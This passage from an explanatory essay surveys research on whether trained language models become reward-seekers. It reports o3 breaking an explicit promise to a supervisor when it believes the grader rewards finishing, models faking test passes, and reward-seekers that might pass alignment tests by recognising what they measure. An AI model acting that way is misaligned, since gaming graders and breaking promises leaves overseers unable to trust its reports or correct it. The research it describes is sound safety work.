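| Does something unintended | Writes code that fakes a pass on the tests, having concluded that this will score higher | A boat in a video game spins in circles to collect points |
| Does what was intended | Decides against faking a pass because a grader would probably notice | Simply solves the problem |

Behaviour alone can't separate the two cases in the bottom row, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

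Researchers trained two copies of the same model on made-up documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because that was what graders would reward.

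They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, and each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
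| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is the most informative number. If training had only made the model inclined to finish tasks, it would have finished them under either belief, especially since the second set of documents said that the leadership wanted it to. Instead, it usually gave up the task. This behaviour comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, although nobody offered the model a reward by itself.

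The 87% was close to the later version's rate before it read any documents. The earlier version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to both sets drawing attention to honesty in general. The difference between the percentages for the two beliefs is therefore more reliable than either percentage alone.

The researchers also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the model's preferences changed little. Training a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

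Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might seek approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified. The experiment can't distinguish these motives, though the difference would matter a great deal once the grader was gone.

The effect may also depend on the model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A course project on a different model doesn't refute the o3 results, but it is evidence that such training doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

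### One habit for many tasks

Turner had already mentioned that training on varied tasks might favour thoughts about reward. Solving mazes and writing sonnets strengthen different skills, but both can strengthen the habit of working out what will score well.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 training attempts and thinks about the grader in 20 of them. In the other 980, it practises habits that each work for only one task. With 10 tasks, each of those habits gets 98 attempts. With 100 tasks, each gets fewer than 10, so thinking about the grader is the model's most practised approach to every task. If the model had started out thinking about the grader half as often, it would take about twice as many tasks for that approach to become the most practised.

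The mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026) shows a similar pattern. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. If initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where reward-seeking dominates and runs where it doesn't is nearly a straight line. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking also has the advantage of being a simple goal. A model that behaves well to gain power later has to keep working out why good behaviour serves that plan, whereas a reward-seeker can aim directly at what scores well.

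Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, turns such arguments into something researchers can measure. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, starts from how often a model shows a trait, such as reasoning about its grader, and quantifies the training pressures that make the trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

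Varying the training tasks is the normal cure for goal misgeneralisation. An agent that has learned to run right will stop doing so if the coin appears in a different place each time. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, correctly anticipating the grader is rewarded whatever the task. Varied training may therefore remove the narrower mistakes while strengthening the agent's tendency to anticipate the grader.

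This risk is especially high when an assistant is trained on many open-ended tasks. Fitness plans, letters of condolence and Spanish lessons have little in common except that somebody scores them. Rubrics and overall marks also leave more room for pleasing the judge than an exact answer does, so thinking about the judge brings the same small, steady advantage that led the litter robot to notice its supervisor. Using a different judge for each task would make any one judge's tastes less useful to know, but the assistant would still benefit from working out who is judging. This argument assumes that the habit of thinking about the judge carries over between tasks. If guessing what a fitness coach likes doesn't help the assistant guess what a bereaved reader needs, it has to learn the habit again for each task, and training on varied tasks doesn't favor the habit.

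### Explaining why

Rewards can strengthen a motive only if the model sometimes acts on it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* therefore argues that developers should try to influence which motives a model explores. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) similarly asks developers to separate a model's behaviour from the motive behind it, and to consider which one a change in training will affect. Developers can make good motives more common before the rewards begin, for example by explaining why some behaviour is good.

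In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

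The same difference appears in language learning. A pupil who knows why Spanish speakers say *usted* to a stranger can work out what to call a new landlord, while one who has only practised exam questions may not be able to. But a good result on one set of fictional dilemmas is limited evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

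A model that already seeks reward could produce this pattern. If a grader penalises it for lying about test results, it may learn only that graders penalise such lies.

OpenAI directly rewarded a model for honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering, and the model improved on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main result on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with their own data and only 100 training steps. The gains were much weaker on two other models, perhaps because the data weren't good enough for them or because newer models have less room to improve. The better scores are encouraging, but a reward-seeker that recognised what the tests measured would also score well.

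### Years without a grader

Nobody can train an assistant on thousands of ten-year attempts to settle in Spain. It would have to learn its motives from short tasks and keep them for years in situations its training never included. The general arguments of Turner and Byrnes therefore matter more for life goals, because both concern which motives an agent keeps when the reward is absent or has changed.

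The experimental results are harder to extend to an assistant that someone uses for years. The 87% and 9% come from a single coding dilemma, and Højmark and colleagues stress that the same model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. OpenAI's conversations and the dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why* are also short, and a model that gives good advice in one conversation may not give it in the thousandth, after the user has spent years asking for something easier. The theory of varied training partly explains how an assistant might acquire its motives, but it doesn't address whether they would last.

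People are the only examples we have of learners with goals on the scale of a lifetime. Someone can refuse a drug all her life because she values a life without it, even though the drug would be rewarding on any day she took it. This shows that a learner can keep a learned value despite a strong reward, but not how to build such a learner, because much besides reinforcement shapes what people want.

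Suppose the woman in Valencia has a tutor that learned to seek reward, which comes from the ratings she gives it every Sunday. It might serve her well for years, because lessons that help her usually please her too. In August she turns the ratings off and goes to the mountains with her neighbours. A tutor trying to improve her Spanish would tell her to leave it at home and talk to her neighbours. But her tutor has no ratings to seek until September, and its training gives her little idea of what it will do.
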